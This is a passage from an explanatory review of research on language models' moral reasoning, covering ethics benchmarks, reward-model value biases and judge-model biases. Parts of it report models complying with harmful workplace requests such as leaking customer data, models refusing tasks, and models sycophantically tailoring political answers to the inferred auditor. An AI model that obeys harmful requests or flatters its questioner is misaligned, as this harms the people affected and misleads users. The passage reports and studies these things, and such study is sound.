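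Those low scores in Hindi could come from poor understanding of the language, so they don't show that models lean towards a different theory in Hindi. This collection also doesn't show how often a model changed its verdict between languages, because the human verdicts differ too. The translated collections are better for that, because the correct answers stay the same and a lower score means that at least some verdicts changed. Models usually scored highest in English on these as well. The exception was a collection of Chinese origin, on which they scored highest in Russian (0.51), with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind.

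The reasons varied less across languages than the verdicts did. Farid and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B score explanations from one model, Qwen3.5-27B, for ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism had the largest share in every language except Hindi, at 38 to 56 percent of the total. In Hindi, deontology had the largest share, at 38 percent.

Farid and colleagues note that the Hindi result fits earlier research on the importance of duty in South Asian ethics, but it could also have more mundane causes. The Hindi explanations were shorter, so they may have left out consequences. The judge's average error was also twice as large in Hindi as in English (0.14 against 0.07) when an expert checked 20 explanations in each language. Utilitarianism was prominent in Arabic, Chinese and Russian, which suggests that the model reasons in mostly the same way across languages.

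Models' answers to trolley problems may depend less on language than their answers to moral questions in general. MINT Lab reports that Jin and colleagues tested trolley problems in 107 languages and found no strong evidence that models treat some languages worse than others. Answers can still vary within a language, however. MINT Lab also describes a study in which Yuan and colleagues gave 20 models dilemmas where both options are defensible. Leading models gave consistent answers only 60 to 80 percent of the time across different formulations of the same dilemma.

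## Ethics benchmarks that models score

Several recent benchmarks use language models to score other models' responses to moral dilemmas. Written moral reasoning needs a grader, unlike a yes-or-no answer to a trolley problem, and hiring philosophers to read thousands of pages is too expensive. The scores depend on the criteria and the judge as well as on the model that wrote the response, so they are harder to interpret than survey answers.

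### Consequentialist or obedient?

Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench (2026) tests models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 100 conflicts of the kind that come up at work. In one, a vice-president of sales demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor wants to bypass protocol and enrol a minor in a cancer study. Three judge models (Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) vote on whether each response leans consequentialist or deontological.

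According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, Claude models from version 4.5 onwards were the most deontological. Opus 4.7 complied with only 24 percent of the requests that would violate a deontological principle. Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-5 models made the fewest outright errors (12.8 percent), but they mostly avoided moral language and followed what the user wanted.

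Grok did what other models refused to do, with little moral reflection. A consequentialist has to reflect, because choosing the act with the best outcome requires estimating the outcomes. In the sales case, a consequentialist would count the harm to the customers and the damage to the company if they found out, and might well refuse. A model that hands over the data because the boss asked for it is being obedient rather than applying a theory of what makes acts right.

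Some of the labels may still be accurate. If a model argues that the study is the child's best chance and then helps to enrol her, it has given a consequentialist reason. So it matters how often the models that complied gave such reasons, which a compliance rate doesn't measure.

One result suggests that complying is different from being consequentialist. Brady also used the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) to push the models towards one theory or the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most, but it also refused more often after any kind of moral instruction. If complying were the consequentialist response, telling Gemini to think like a consequentialist should have made it refuse less.

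Reversing the request would distinguish an obedient model from a consequentialist one. Suppose a nurse has promised a dying patient not to tell his sister about his illness, which is hereditary. The sister could still be treated in time, but the nurse asks a model to write her a letter that doesn't reveal the illness. An obedient model writes it, as does a model that thinks the promise must be kept. A consequentialist model objects because the sister may die.

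*ManagerBench* uses similar conflicts. In each scenario, a model must choose between a harmful action that achieves a business goal and a safe one that achieves less. The benchmark describes this as a trade-off between safety and pragmatism, without using moral theories. Much of what Philosophy Bench measures could be described the same way.

A single scale from deontology to consequentialism also cannot represent a common mixture of views. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tested 15 models on utilitarian dilemmas and found that most of them strongly favoured impartial beneficence (helping strangers as readily as friends) but rejected instrumental harm (hurting one person as a means of helping others). Utilitarians accept both, at least when the benefits outweigh the harm. This pattern matched neither an established moral theory nor the views of ordinary people. A model like this could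 recommend the most cost-effective charities but refuse to push a man off a footbridge to save others, and its position on the scale would depend on which of the two a benchmark tested.

Claude differed most from the other models on honesty, often refusing a task outright rather than breaking a norm. This leaning is probably deliberate, because Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, sets standards of honesty "substantially higher" than the usual human ones. The leaning isn't necessarily deontological, since a rule consequentialist could defend the same standards by arguing that a model talking to millions of people would do a lot of damage by lying.

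System prompts with deontological instructions made models much more sceptical of arguments that appeal to good outcomes, while consequentialist instructions had a weaker effect. Developers already train these models to refuse some requests, so an instruction to respect duties may reinforce that training. *EigenBench* (2025), in which models score one another's responses against a written set of values, found that the prompt explained most of the variation in scores and the model's own disposition explained the small remainder. A ranking of models at their default settings is therefore a poor guide to how they will behave in a product with a long system prompt.

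The Decoder doesn't report how often Brady's three judges agreed. If many votes split two to one, replacing a single judge could change the order of the models. The judges come from three of the four companies whose models the benchmark compares, and a majority vote can't correct a leaning that the judges share. If each of the 100 scenarios counted once, the 24 percent for Opus 4.7 could be off by about eight points either way by chance.

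### Criteria written by moral philosophers

In *MoReBench* (2025), a judge model checks each response against individual criteria instead of sorting whole responses into theories. The benchmark has 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria, written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. In about 59 percent of the dilemmas, someone asks for advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In the rest, the model has to decide how to act. In one, it is a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

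Each dilemma has 20 to 49 criteria, weighted from −3 for a critically detrimental feature to +3 for a critically important one. The largest group, 39 percent, concerns whether the reasoning identifies the relevant moral considerations. The main scores are for the reasoning a model generates before its answer, although for closed models such as OpenAI's the judge usually sees only a summary of this reasoning. A harder version also adjusts for length, so reasoning of 2,000 characters gets half the points it would get at 1,000.

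The judge is GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. To choose it, the researchers had two experts separately mark responses to 100 of the dilemmas, then compared several candidate judges with one of the experts on 7,176 decisions. They used macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises the criteria a response meets and how well it recognises those it fails. GPT-oss-120b scored 0.763 on the part of the data where it did worst. GPT-5 scored 0.775 but cost $156 to run, compared with $2 for GPT-oss-120b.

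How good is 0.763? The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.75 on a different measure, Cohen's kappa, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. If two graders mark the same share of criteria as met, the measures are related by a simple formula:

macro-F1 = (1 + kappa) / 2

By this formula, the experts' kappa of 0.75 corresponds to a macro-F1 of about 0.875, and the judge's macro-F1 of 0.763 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.53. The judge therefore agrees with an expert clearly less than a second expert does, though the comparison is a little harsh because it uses the judge's worst result. Random errors mostly cancel out over 23,000 criteria, but any bias towards one kind of answer would remain.

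*MoReBench* tests whether its scoring favours one conclusion over another. For 30 dilemmas, six experts wrote reasoning for a conclusion chosen at random, and five other experts wrote equally careful reasoning for the opposite conclusion. The average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly, which the paper treats as evidence that the scoring is unbiased.

The nearly equal averages are weaker evidence of impartial scoring than they seem. Suppose the scoring adds 0.1 to any piece of reasoning that recommends breaking a rule for a better outcome. Because the first group's conclusions were random, about half the pieces in each group would get the bonus, and the two averages would still be nearly equal. The test could detect a preference for the first group's work but not a consistent preference for a moral theory. Sorting the same 60 pieces by the kind of conclusion they defend and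 comparing the scores again would be a much better test.

### Scores under five theories

A separate part of the benchmark, MoReBench-Theory, has 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories. For these, the experts wrote criteria strictly in line with the theory in question:

- Bentham's act utilitarianism, on which the right act produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain
- Kant's deontology, which requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow
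- Aristotle's virtue ethics
- Scanlon's contractualism
- Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from the bargains that self-interested people would strike

*MoReBench* reports that models are partial to certain theories, such as Bentham's and Kant's, and suggests that popular training methods might be responsible.

The word "partial" overstates this result. A high score under Bentham's theory shows that a model can reason well as a Benthamite when the task calls for it, not that it favours the theory. A Kantian who has taught utilitarianism for years would also score highly. To learn which theory a model favours, researchers have to let it choose, as the surveys do.

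Scores could also differ between theories for more mundane reasons. Bentham's theory, unlike Aristotle's, gives a fairly clear procedure, which is to list who gains pleasure, who suffers and how much, and a judge can easily tick off the items. Far more has been published on Kant than on Gauthier, so models have had more to learn from. Scores for Gauthier's theory would also be lower if its scenarios were harder or the experts who wrote their criteria were stricter. Giving models the same scenarios under all five theories, and having philosophers do the task as well, would show how much of the gap remains. If philosophers also scored lower under Gauthier's theory, the gap would be weak evidence about models.

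### Precaution, faith and other contested criteria

One kind of criterion in *MoReBench* penalizes illegal or harmful advice. Penalizing harm is fairly uncontroversial, but penalizing illegality is less so. The political philosopher John Rawls argued that civil disobedience can be justified, and many philosophers would think worse of an adviser who ruled out every illegal option under an unjust government. The largest group of criteria, on identifying relevant considerations, may also favor some moral views, though less obviously. Someone who thinks that promises, fairness and loyalty each matter in themselves will list many considerations. A strict Benthamite thinks that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, so the judge may mark down a response as careless for leaving out considerations that a Benthamite wouldn't miss.

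Other benchmarks openly adopt contested views. People who want to train models to be more compassionate towards animals helped build MORU (Moral Reasoning under Uncertainty), which tests whether a model's compassion extends to aliens, digital minds and vulnerable people. It has 67 questions, each in English, Malay and Hindi. Two small models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, grade the answers on 16 dimensions.

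One dimension is precaution towards novel entities. In a typical question, researchers have found organisms in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa. The chief geologist wants to drill faster and collect 50 percent more water samples before the weather closes in, but doing so would probably kill any organisms nearby. Nobody knows whether the organisms can suffer.

Gauthier would see no reason to hold back for the organisms' sake, because they can't bargain with us and we gain nothing from sparing them. Kant held that we have duties only to rational beings, and that cruelty to animals is wrong because it makes people crueller to one another. Even a utilitarian who takes animal suffering very seriously might object to the word "precaution". They would multiply the chance that the organisms suffer by the amount of suffering, compare the result with the value of the samples, and drill if the samples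 were worth more. By contrast, someone who thinks all living things deserve respect would say it doesn't matter whether the organisms can suffer.

MORU applies the same concern to software, with questions such as what to consider before terminating thousands of basic virtual agents. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough to produce a mind, so on his view these agents have no minds that would call for caution.

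All the models scored poorly on this dimension, which could mean that they side with Gauthier, that they think drilling is worth the risk, or just that they did not consider the issue. The totals are even harder to interpret because they also count actionability, which is useful in advice but has little to do with compassion for aliens. GPT-5.2 came first with 84.4 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 last with 67.6 percent, and one of the larger gaps between them was on actionability, where GPT-5.2 scored 99 percent and Claude 76 percent.

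Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, are just as open about their commitments. They asked 20 models 807 questions about seven areas of life, including finances, health and faith. Judge models scored the responses against a pluralistic account of flourishing and, in the role of a Christian expert, against a Christian one. Scores against the Christian account were about 17 points lower overall and 31 points lower on faith.

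Skytland and colleagues conclude that models default to "procedural secularism", meaning that they avoid theological commitments, put individual autonomy first, and use the language of therapy or consensus. But the questions and the arithmetic were the same in both versions, so the drop in scores comes from the judges' new role and criteria. A Stoic or Marxist version would probably lower the scores too, since models rarely give a Stoic answer to a question about rent unless the user requests one. The drop is good evidence that models rarely volunteer Christian ideas, but it doesn't show whether they avoid them more than other ideas of the same kind. Testing that would require a second worldview.

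They also blame the training objectives rather than a technical limitation. Telling the models to answer as Christians would be an easy way to check part of this, because if the scores recovered, the models must already have had the ability.

One of the criteria, called tangential integration, gives credit for raising relevant moral or theological considerations that the question did not ask about. An answer about credit card debt could earn it by mentioning stewardship, the idea that God entrusts people with money so that they can serve others. Most philosophers would reject the theology, since few are theists. Some would reject the criterion even without the theology, because they think an adviser should help people with the aims they already have. A Muslim philosopher might like the criterion but want different considerations. Thomas Aquinas thought that reason can discover much of morality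 without scripture, and a Christian who agrees with him could regard a prudent, honest answer about debt as good advice even if it never mentions God.

The way scores are combined also reflects a contested view. Skytland and colleagues use a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, because they hold that flourishing requires coherence across every area of life. If a model scores 90 in six areas and 30 in the seventh, its ordinary average is 81 but its geometric mean is 77. A zero in any area would make the geometric mean zero. Someone who thinks great success in a few areas can make a life go well would want the ordinary average.

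### Reasonable verdicts in place of correct ones

If every set of criteria favours somebody's view, researchers could stop scoring models on whether they reach the right verdict. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts, and only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of whether it matched that standard.

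Snoswell and colleagues argue that on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, reasonable people can disagree. A benchmark then has to combine people's judgments somehow, and different methods give different results. The combined judgments can even contradict one another when each person's are consistent. Suppose three graders agree that a nurse may lie to a patient only if the lie would prevent serious harm and the patient has not asked for the truth. They disagree about the facts:

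| | Lie would prevent serious harm | Patient has not asked for the truth | Lie is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | yes | yes | yes |
| Grader B | yes | no | no |
| Grader C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority holds that both conditions are met and that the lie is still wrong, a combination no individual grader believes. Three judge models that vote on separate criteria can produce the same result.

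Snoswell and colleagues would instead hold models to the standards people apply to one another. A model's verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should have adequate reasons for them, it should treat morally similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be reasonable. Such a model is predictable enough for people with different moral views to cooperate with, even when they disagree with it.

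A moral realist, who thinks moral questions have right answers, can accept the proposal on the grounds that nobody has a reliable way to check a benchmark against the moral facts. But someone still has to decide the acceptable range. Peter Singer has argued that people in rich countries ought to keep giving money away until giving more would hurt them as much as it helped others. Most people find this far too demanding. A judge that took common sense as the limit would mark Singer down for his conclusion, however good his argument, and so would favour theories close to common sense.

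Benchmarks that score consistency may not be neutral either, because people disagree about which cases are alike. Someone who counts only deaths would call it inconsistent to divert a trolley to save five people but refuse to push a man in front of it to save them, while a deontologist would not. A benchmark can avoid this problem by changing only details that are irrelevant under every serious moral theory, such as the names of the people involved.

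A benchmark can also compare a model's general principles with its verdicts on particular cases. MINT Lab describes a 2024 study that did this with GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The models' answers within each questionnaire were about as consistent as people's, but the values they endorsed in the abstract explained only 1 to 10 percent of the variation in their judgments of concrete cases, compared with 17 to 38 percent for people. Both models are old, and newer ones may be more consistent. Because the figures for people are also low, it would be odd to demand perfect consistency from models.

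Snoswell and colleagues also object that nearly all the papers they surveyed gave models neatly packaged cases that point out what is morally relevant. The same objection applies to most of the benchmarks here. MORU's question about the virtual agents, for example, asks outright for the "ethical factors" to consider. Listing several doesn't show that a model would have thought about ethics if it had only been told to free up some memory.

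They also recommend breaking moral justification into steps and scoring each one against human experts. They hope models trained to recognise good moral reasoning could then help train others to produce it, but any scoring errors would carry over into that training.

### Right answers that scored zero

Scoring can go wrong even when nobody disagrees about the answer. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues tested whether models can follow moral arguments, regardless of whether they endorse the conclusions, in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (2026). They had a model extract the main arguments from *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Experts reviewed these arguments and removed about a third. The models under test were then given an argument's premises and asked for the conclusion, or given the conclusion and asked for the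 premises.

A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared each answer with the reference version. It agreed moderately with a human grader (kappa of about 0.52). The final score, F1, combines precision (the share of a model's claims that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct claims that the model found). If a model lists four conclusions, including the only correct one, it has perfect recall but 25 percent precision, which gives an F1 of 0.4.

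Twelve models scored only 0.39 to 0.51. Kierans and colleagues read the reasoning that Claude Opus 4.5 had generated and found several mechanical causes of lost points. Models often listed three to six conclusions when only one counted as correct. Sometimes they stated a more general conclusion than the reference did. They also split claims in two. If the reference said that deception and breaking promises are wrong, a model might list "deception is wrong" and "breaking promises is wrong" separately. The judge compared each item with the reference on its own, so neither matched and the answer scored zero.

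Scores rose when the prompt said how many premises to list, from 0.51 to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.49 to 0.67 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But asking for exactly one conclusion lowered Gemini's score to 0.20, because it got no credit when its one answer was wrong. Removing the encyclopedia passage barely lowered scores and often raised them, which suggests that the models already knew these arguments. They may therefore be worse at following an argument they have never seen.

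When every model received the same improved instructions, the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58 and GPT-5.1 led by about 0.09. Kierans and colleagues are cautious about that lead because they chose the judge by how well it matched human grades on answers from two other models, so it may be less reliable on answers in a different style. A single model also wrote all the reference arguments, and other models might have found different ones in the same articles.

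An error like the one with split claims could easily be mistaken for a philosophical leaning. Deontologists tend to list duties, while utilitarians can often state a conclusion as a single principle. If deontological reference answers joined more claims with "and", models would lose more points on deontology, and someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the models understood deontology less well. Rewriting the reference answers so that each contains a single claim would remove the problem without requiring agreement about ethics.

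## Whether reward models and judges favour positions they hold

A model that one-boxes in Newcomb's problem need not mark down a good essay that defends two-boxing. Philosophy teachers often give high marks to essays whose conclusions they reject, and a judge model might do the same. It could even favour the position it rejects. If defences of one-boxing are much more common in its training text, it might score another one as ordinary and a defence of two-boxing as original. Reward models output only scores, so they give no stated answers that could be used to predict which positions they favour.

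A judge's own answers could still be connected to the scores it gives. To decide whether an essay on Newcomb's problem "answers the strongest objection", a judge must estimate how strong the objections are, and whatever leads it to answer "one box" may also lead it to overrate the objections to two-boxing. Its leaning would then be part of its best estimate of the essay's quality, so telling it to be impartial would probably not remove the leaning.

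To find out whether a model favours positions it holds, researchers have to examine the scores it gives. The most careful work of this kind studies reward models, but it uses single words instead of essays.

### Love and freedom

Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model, the base model, on preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reward model keeps values from the base model. They studied ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2.

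Their method comes from a 2025 study by some of the same researchers. They asked reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer. Sorting the scores shows which one-token answers a model rates highest and lowest. A reward model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

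Two words are too few to show a pattern, so the 2026 study used word lists that psychologists had compiled and checked. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, the forming of relationships ("love", "friends"). To save computation, Christian and colleagues scored only the nouns on this list, as answers to 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

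The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the question asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal matters because a model that favoured certain words whatever the question would have ranked them highly both times.

Cohen's d, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations, was 0.40 to 0.43. Researchers usually call an effect this size small to medium, though Christian and colleagues call it medium. If the ranks followed bell curves, the average member of one group would rank above about two-thirds of the other group.

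The Llama-based reward models favour agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based ones. Both groups had more communion words than agency words among the ten tokens that each model scored highest. The Llama-based models had an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

A second list covers five moral concerns: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about the other three lower. When the question asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The Llama-based models ranked authority words higher for both questions, so the result is not evidence that they value authority.

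### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues next looked for the same pattern in the base models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They measured how likely each model was to give each word as an answer, and found the same split between agency and communion. The split appeared in both the chat versions and the versions trained only to predict text, so at least some of the difference existed before any training on human preferences.

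They also asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. Training with a reward makes high-scoring words more likely, so one can work backwards from the change in probabilities. The simplest measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a word, but it gives huge values to words that neither model would ever say. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

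score = ½(*p* + *q*) × (log *q* − log *p*)

Here *p* is Gemma's probability for the word and *q* is Llama's. If *p* is 5 percent and *q* is 40 percent, the score is about 0.47. If *p* is 0.0001 percent and *q* is 0.01 percent, the ratio rises from 8 to 100, but the score falls to about 0.0002.

Out of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pairing, and the gap generally grew with model size.

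The ten public reward models came from several developers, who might have used different data. To control for this, the researchers trained their own reward models from the small Llama and Gemma chat models, with identical settings and data. On a set of about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start, narrowed for the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant.

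Training on more data reduced the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models. In tests with 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from a second data set, it took roughly 100,000 to largely remove the difference. The source of the data mattered little. But reward models built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and the gap between them and the others remained after 100,000 preferences. A public pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. Their developers had used a method that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its values.

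So two developers could buy the same preference data, train in the same way and get reward models with different values. Checking the data for bias or choosing the raters carefully would not reveal the difference.

### From words to moral theories

None of this shows that a reward model favours a moral theory. "Freedom" and "love" do not divide consequentialists from deontologists. Kant, a deontologist, based morality on the freedom of rational beings, and John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote one of the most famous defences of liberty. A reward model that scores the word "freedom" highly could therefore favour either theory.

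Better words, such as "duty" and "happiness", would not entirely solve the problem, because a deontologist can agree that happiness is the greatest thing there is. The question "What is the greatest thing ever?" is about what is good, and the two theories differ mainly over what we may do to bring it about.

Extrapolating from a word to an essay is also a large step. A one-word answer has almost nothing to score except the word, while an essay has a structure, examples and replies to objections. Christian and colleagues point out that the 2025 study found similar patterns in high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens, but those are still too short to contain an argument. The preference for certain words could have little effect on the score of a 1,000-word essay, or its effect could accumulate over the many words.

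### Political opinions

Researchers have studied models more on politics than on any other contested subject. According to Christian and colleagues, Fulay and colleagues observed political bias in reward models in 2024 but did not identify its source. The work on base models suggests one possible source, though Christian and colleagues did not test political views.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven reward models score each possible answer to 493 questions from surveys of the American public. Elle turned the scores into percentages, as if each model were a population with divided opinions, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Groups with more extreme political ideologies were among the worst matches. The order of the groups, from best to worst match,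 was fairly similar for all seven models (an average correlation of 0.67). Prompts that described a group did not correct the mismatch.

The conversion to percentages makes this hard to interpret. If a reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, Elle's formula turns them into 73 and 27 percent. If it gives them 0.2 and 0.1, they become 52 and 48 percent, although the order is the same. A reward model with a narrow range of scores would therefore give every answer a similar percentage, and would best match the groups whose members disagree most. This could explain why groups with extreme views matched so badly. Elle notes that training depends on the order of the scores rather than their absolute size, so comparing each model's highest-scoring answer directly with each group's most common answer would be useful.

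Chat models' own answers lean more clearly in one direction. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models leaned left on all three questionnaires it used. It argues that models adapt their answers to the kind of person who seems to be asking. A judge given only an essay and a rubric gets different cues about its audience, so its scores might not lean the same way as its questionnaire answers.

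There is one result on political ratings, but it is inconclusive. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Rotaru and colleagues in which models rated left-leaning news outlets as more credible and objective than right-leaning ones. The ratings could reflect a political lean, but the outlets might also differ in accuracy, in which case an accurate rater would score them differently too.

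### Judges on questions without consensus

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing directly whether judges favour positions they hold. They gathered questions on which people disagree, such as whether DACA (a US programme for immigrants who arrived as children) is good for America, and whether there are parallel universes. One set has 43 moral dilemmas on which at most 70 percent of the people surveyed had given the same answer. In one, four patients will be paralysed unless doctors take bone marrow from a fifth person, which would paralyse that person.

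Five models first answered the questions themselves, with "debatable" or a similar reply as an option. Each model then judged two texts of at most 100 words, one for each side, written by another copy of the same model. A third copy checked that neither text conceded the other's point. In one format, the judge compared the two texts and could declare a tie. In the other, it scored each text separately from 0 to 10. The table gives the percentage of neutral results on the 43 dilemmas.

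| Model | Neutral answer | Tie when comparing texts | Same score for both texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84 | 39 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40 | 3 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47 | 1 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 3 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 79 | 14 | 21 |

All five models were less neutral when comparing texts than when answering questions. This is good evidence that a model's careful answers do not guarantee even-handed verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, called three-quarters of the dilemmas debatable but almost never declared a tie when comparing texts.

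But a judge that picks a winner does not necessarily favour that side's position. Two texts of 100 words are rarely equally good, and a fair judge who thinks a dilemma is debatable can still prefer one of them. The results also depend heavily on the format. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 3 percent of comparisons but gave equal scores 60 percent of the time, perhaps because most texts got high marks and the top of the scale has only a few whole numbers.

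The size of the gaps is not evidence of a lean either. When judges scored the texts separately, the winning side led by an average of 1.13 points, counting a win for either side as positive. A judge with no lean would produce an average gap of about 1.1 points if the difference between its two scores were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1.4.

Radharapu and colleagues describe some verdicts that suggest the judges favour particular positions. In moral dilemmas, the judges often used utilitarian reasoning, such as giving priority to saving more lives, and on diet they promoted vegetarianism for health and environmental reasons. The paper gives these as examples and doesn't count how often the judges sided with the other view. It also reports, based on the judges' explanations, that they put the quality of reasoning ahead of the position taken.

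In the same paper, models also debated each other over three rounds before a judge. Each judge declared ties at about the same rate whichever models were debating. The paper takes this as a sign that the judge's stance is inherent, but the tie rate measures how decisive a judge is, not which side it prefers. A judge could declare a tie in one debate in five, whoever takes part, and still pick the winners of the others on merit.

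GPT-4o also judged answers such as "yes" and "no" given without any argument. It gave both answers the same score in 78 percent of the moral dilemmas and 95 percent of one set of political and social controversies. Nearly all of these answers got the lowest marks because they were very short, so the scores cannot show whether GPT-4o favours one side.

The same data could be used to test whether the model favours positions it holds, by calculating how often the winning text defended the model's own answer. Many answers were neutral, but GPT-4o took a side on about 70 percent of the moral dilemmas when the prompt did not offer a neutral option. If the text on that side won much more than half the time, GPT-4o's verdicts would tend to match its answers, though this might be because it wrote better texts for its own side.

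### The tests that judges usually face

Researchers have tested judges for many other biases. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12. Seven concern the style of a response: its length, formatting, citations, confidence, emotional tone, amount of detail and agreement with the user. Two concern text added around the responses, either a claim that most people prefer one of them or a phrase that makes the second look like the result of more thought. The other three are the order of the responses and signs of the writer's gender or race.

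The test starts with pairs of responses in which people have preferred one. For most style biases, a model rewrites the pair so that the worse response has the tempting feature, such as a made-up citation, and the better one lacks it. The score is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. Among 18 judges, it ranged from 10 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42 percent for Prometheus-7B, which was trained specifically to judge. Accurate judges were not always robust. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B were both right about 83 percent of the time on the original pairs, but one was misled twice as often as the other.

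None of the 12 concerns the view that a text defends. The closest are agreement with the user and agreement with the majority, but either could produce a lean only if the prompt revealed what the user or most philosophers think. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studies confirmation bias, but it also relies on a hint, a false assessment that the researchers gave judges and attributed to an expert. In one case, a judge confirmed that a program had moved all 200 rows of a database correctly but still failed it because the supposed expert had.

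"Fallacy oversight", the tendency to check whether a conclusion is correct and miss errors in the reasoning, may be more relevant. It is listed in *BiasScope* (2026) and in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a catalogue that researchers still use. Zhou and colleagues exclude it because they regard it as a lack of ability, not a bias. That seems right for arithmetic. But suppose a judge that answers "physicalism" when asked for its own position misses fallacies in 30 percent of physicalist essays and 15 percent of dualist ones. Lack of ability would explain why it misses fallacies, but not why it misses them twice as often in physicalist essays.

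A judge may also have the information it needs and not use it. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) studied 50 judges on pairs where the better-looking answer was the worse one. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels only 46 percent of the time, but a small classifier trained on their internal activity matched them 85 percent of the time. The same technique could show whether a judge that passes a bad physicalist essay has missed the fallacy in it.

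JudgeBiasBench could be adapted to test whether a judge leans towards a philosophical position. Researchers would use pairs of essays in which one contains a fallacy plain enough that philosophers on both sides agree it is worse. They would then compare how often the judge prefers the flawed essay when it defends physicalism and when it defends dualism. This wouldn't require essays of equal quality, which are hard to make, but it would detect only a lean strong enough to outweigh an obvious mistake.

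### Matched essays for rival views

There is no known study comparing judges' scores for equally good essays on rival philosophical theories, though one may exist. In a simple design, writers would produce pairs of essays, for example one defending moral realism and one attacking it, with the same length, style and structure. Philosophers would rate the essays for quality, and a judge model would score each one in a separate conversation. The judge's lean would be the average difference between its scores for the two sides, after adjusting for any difference in quality.

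Researchers should recruit equal numbers of realist and anti-realist philosophers, because the philosophers' own leanings could affect their ratings. A panel that matched the PhilPapers Survey would contain more realists than anti-realists and might overrate the realist essays. If it did, a fair judge would appear to lean towards anti-realism when compared with the panel.

How many pairs would it take to detect a lean of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale? For the usual statistical standards, the number is approximately

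*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

where *d* is the lean and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between the two scores in each pair. The 1.96 means that a fair judge would fail the test only 5 percent of the time, and the 0.84 means that the test would catch a real lean of size *d* 80 percent of the time. If *s* is 1 and *d* is 0.2, this gives 7.84 / 0.04 = 196 pairs. The table shows other cases, including the standard deviation of 1.4 that would fit the gaps in Radharapu and colleagues' study.

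| Lean to detect | Pairs if *s* = 1 | Pairs if *s* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 784 | 1,537 |
| 0.2 points | 196 | 384 |
| 0.5 points | 31 | 61 |

Scoring the same pair many times averages out the randomness in the judge's scores but not the differences between essays, so it can't replace adding more pairs. If the essays alone would give a standard deviation of 0.8 and the judge's randomness brings the total to 1, even unlimited repetition would only reduce the number of pairs needed from 196 to 125. The pairs also have to be reasonably independent. If one author wrote all 196 and happened to be better at defending realism, the calculation would make the result look far more certain than it is.

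The main expense is the philosophers' time. The 196 pairs contain 392 essays, and if two philosophers from each side rate every essay, they will do 1,568 readings. At 20 minutes each, the readings would take more than 500 hours.

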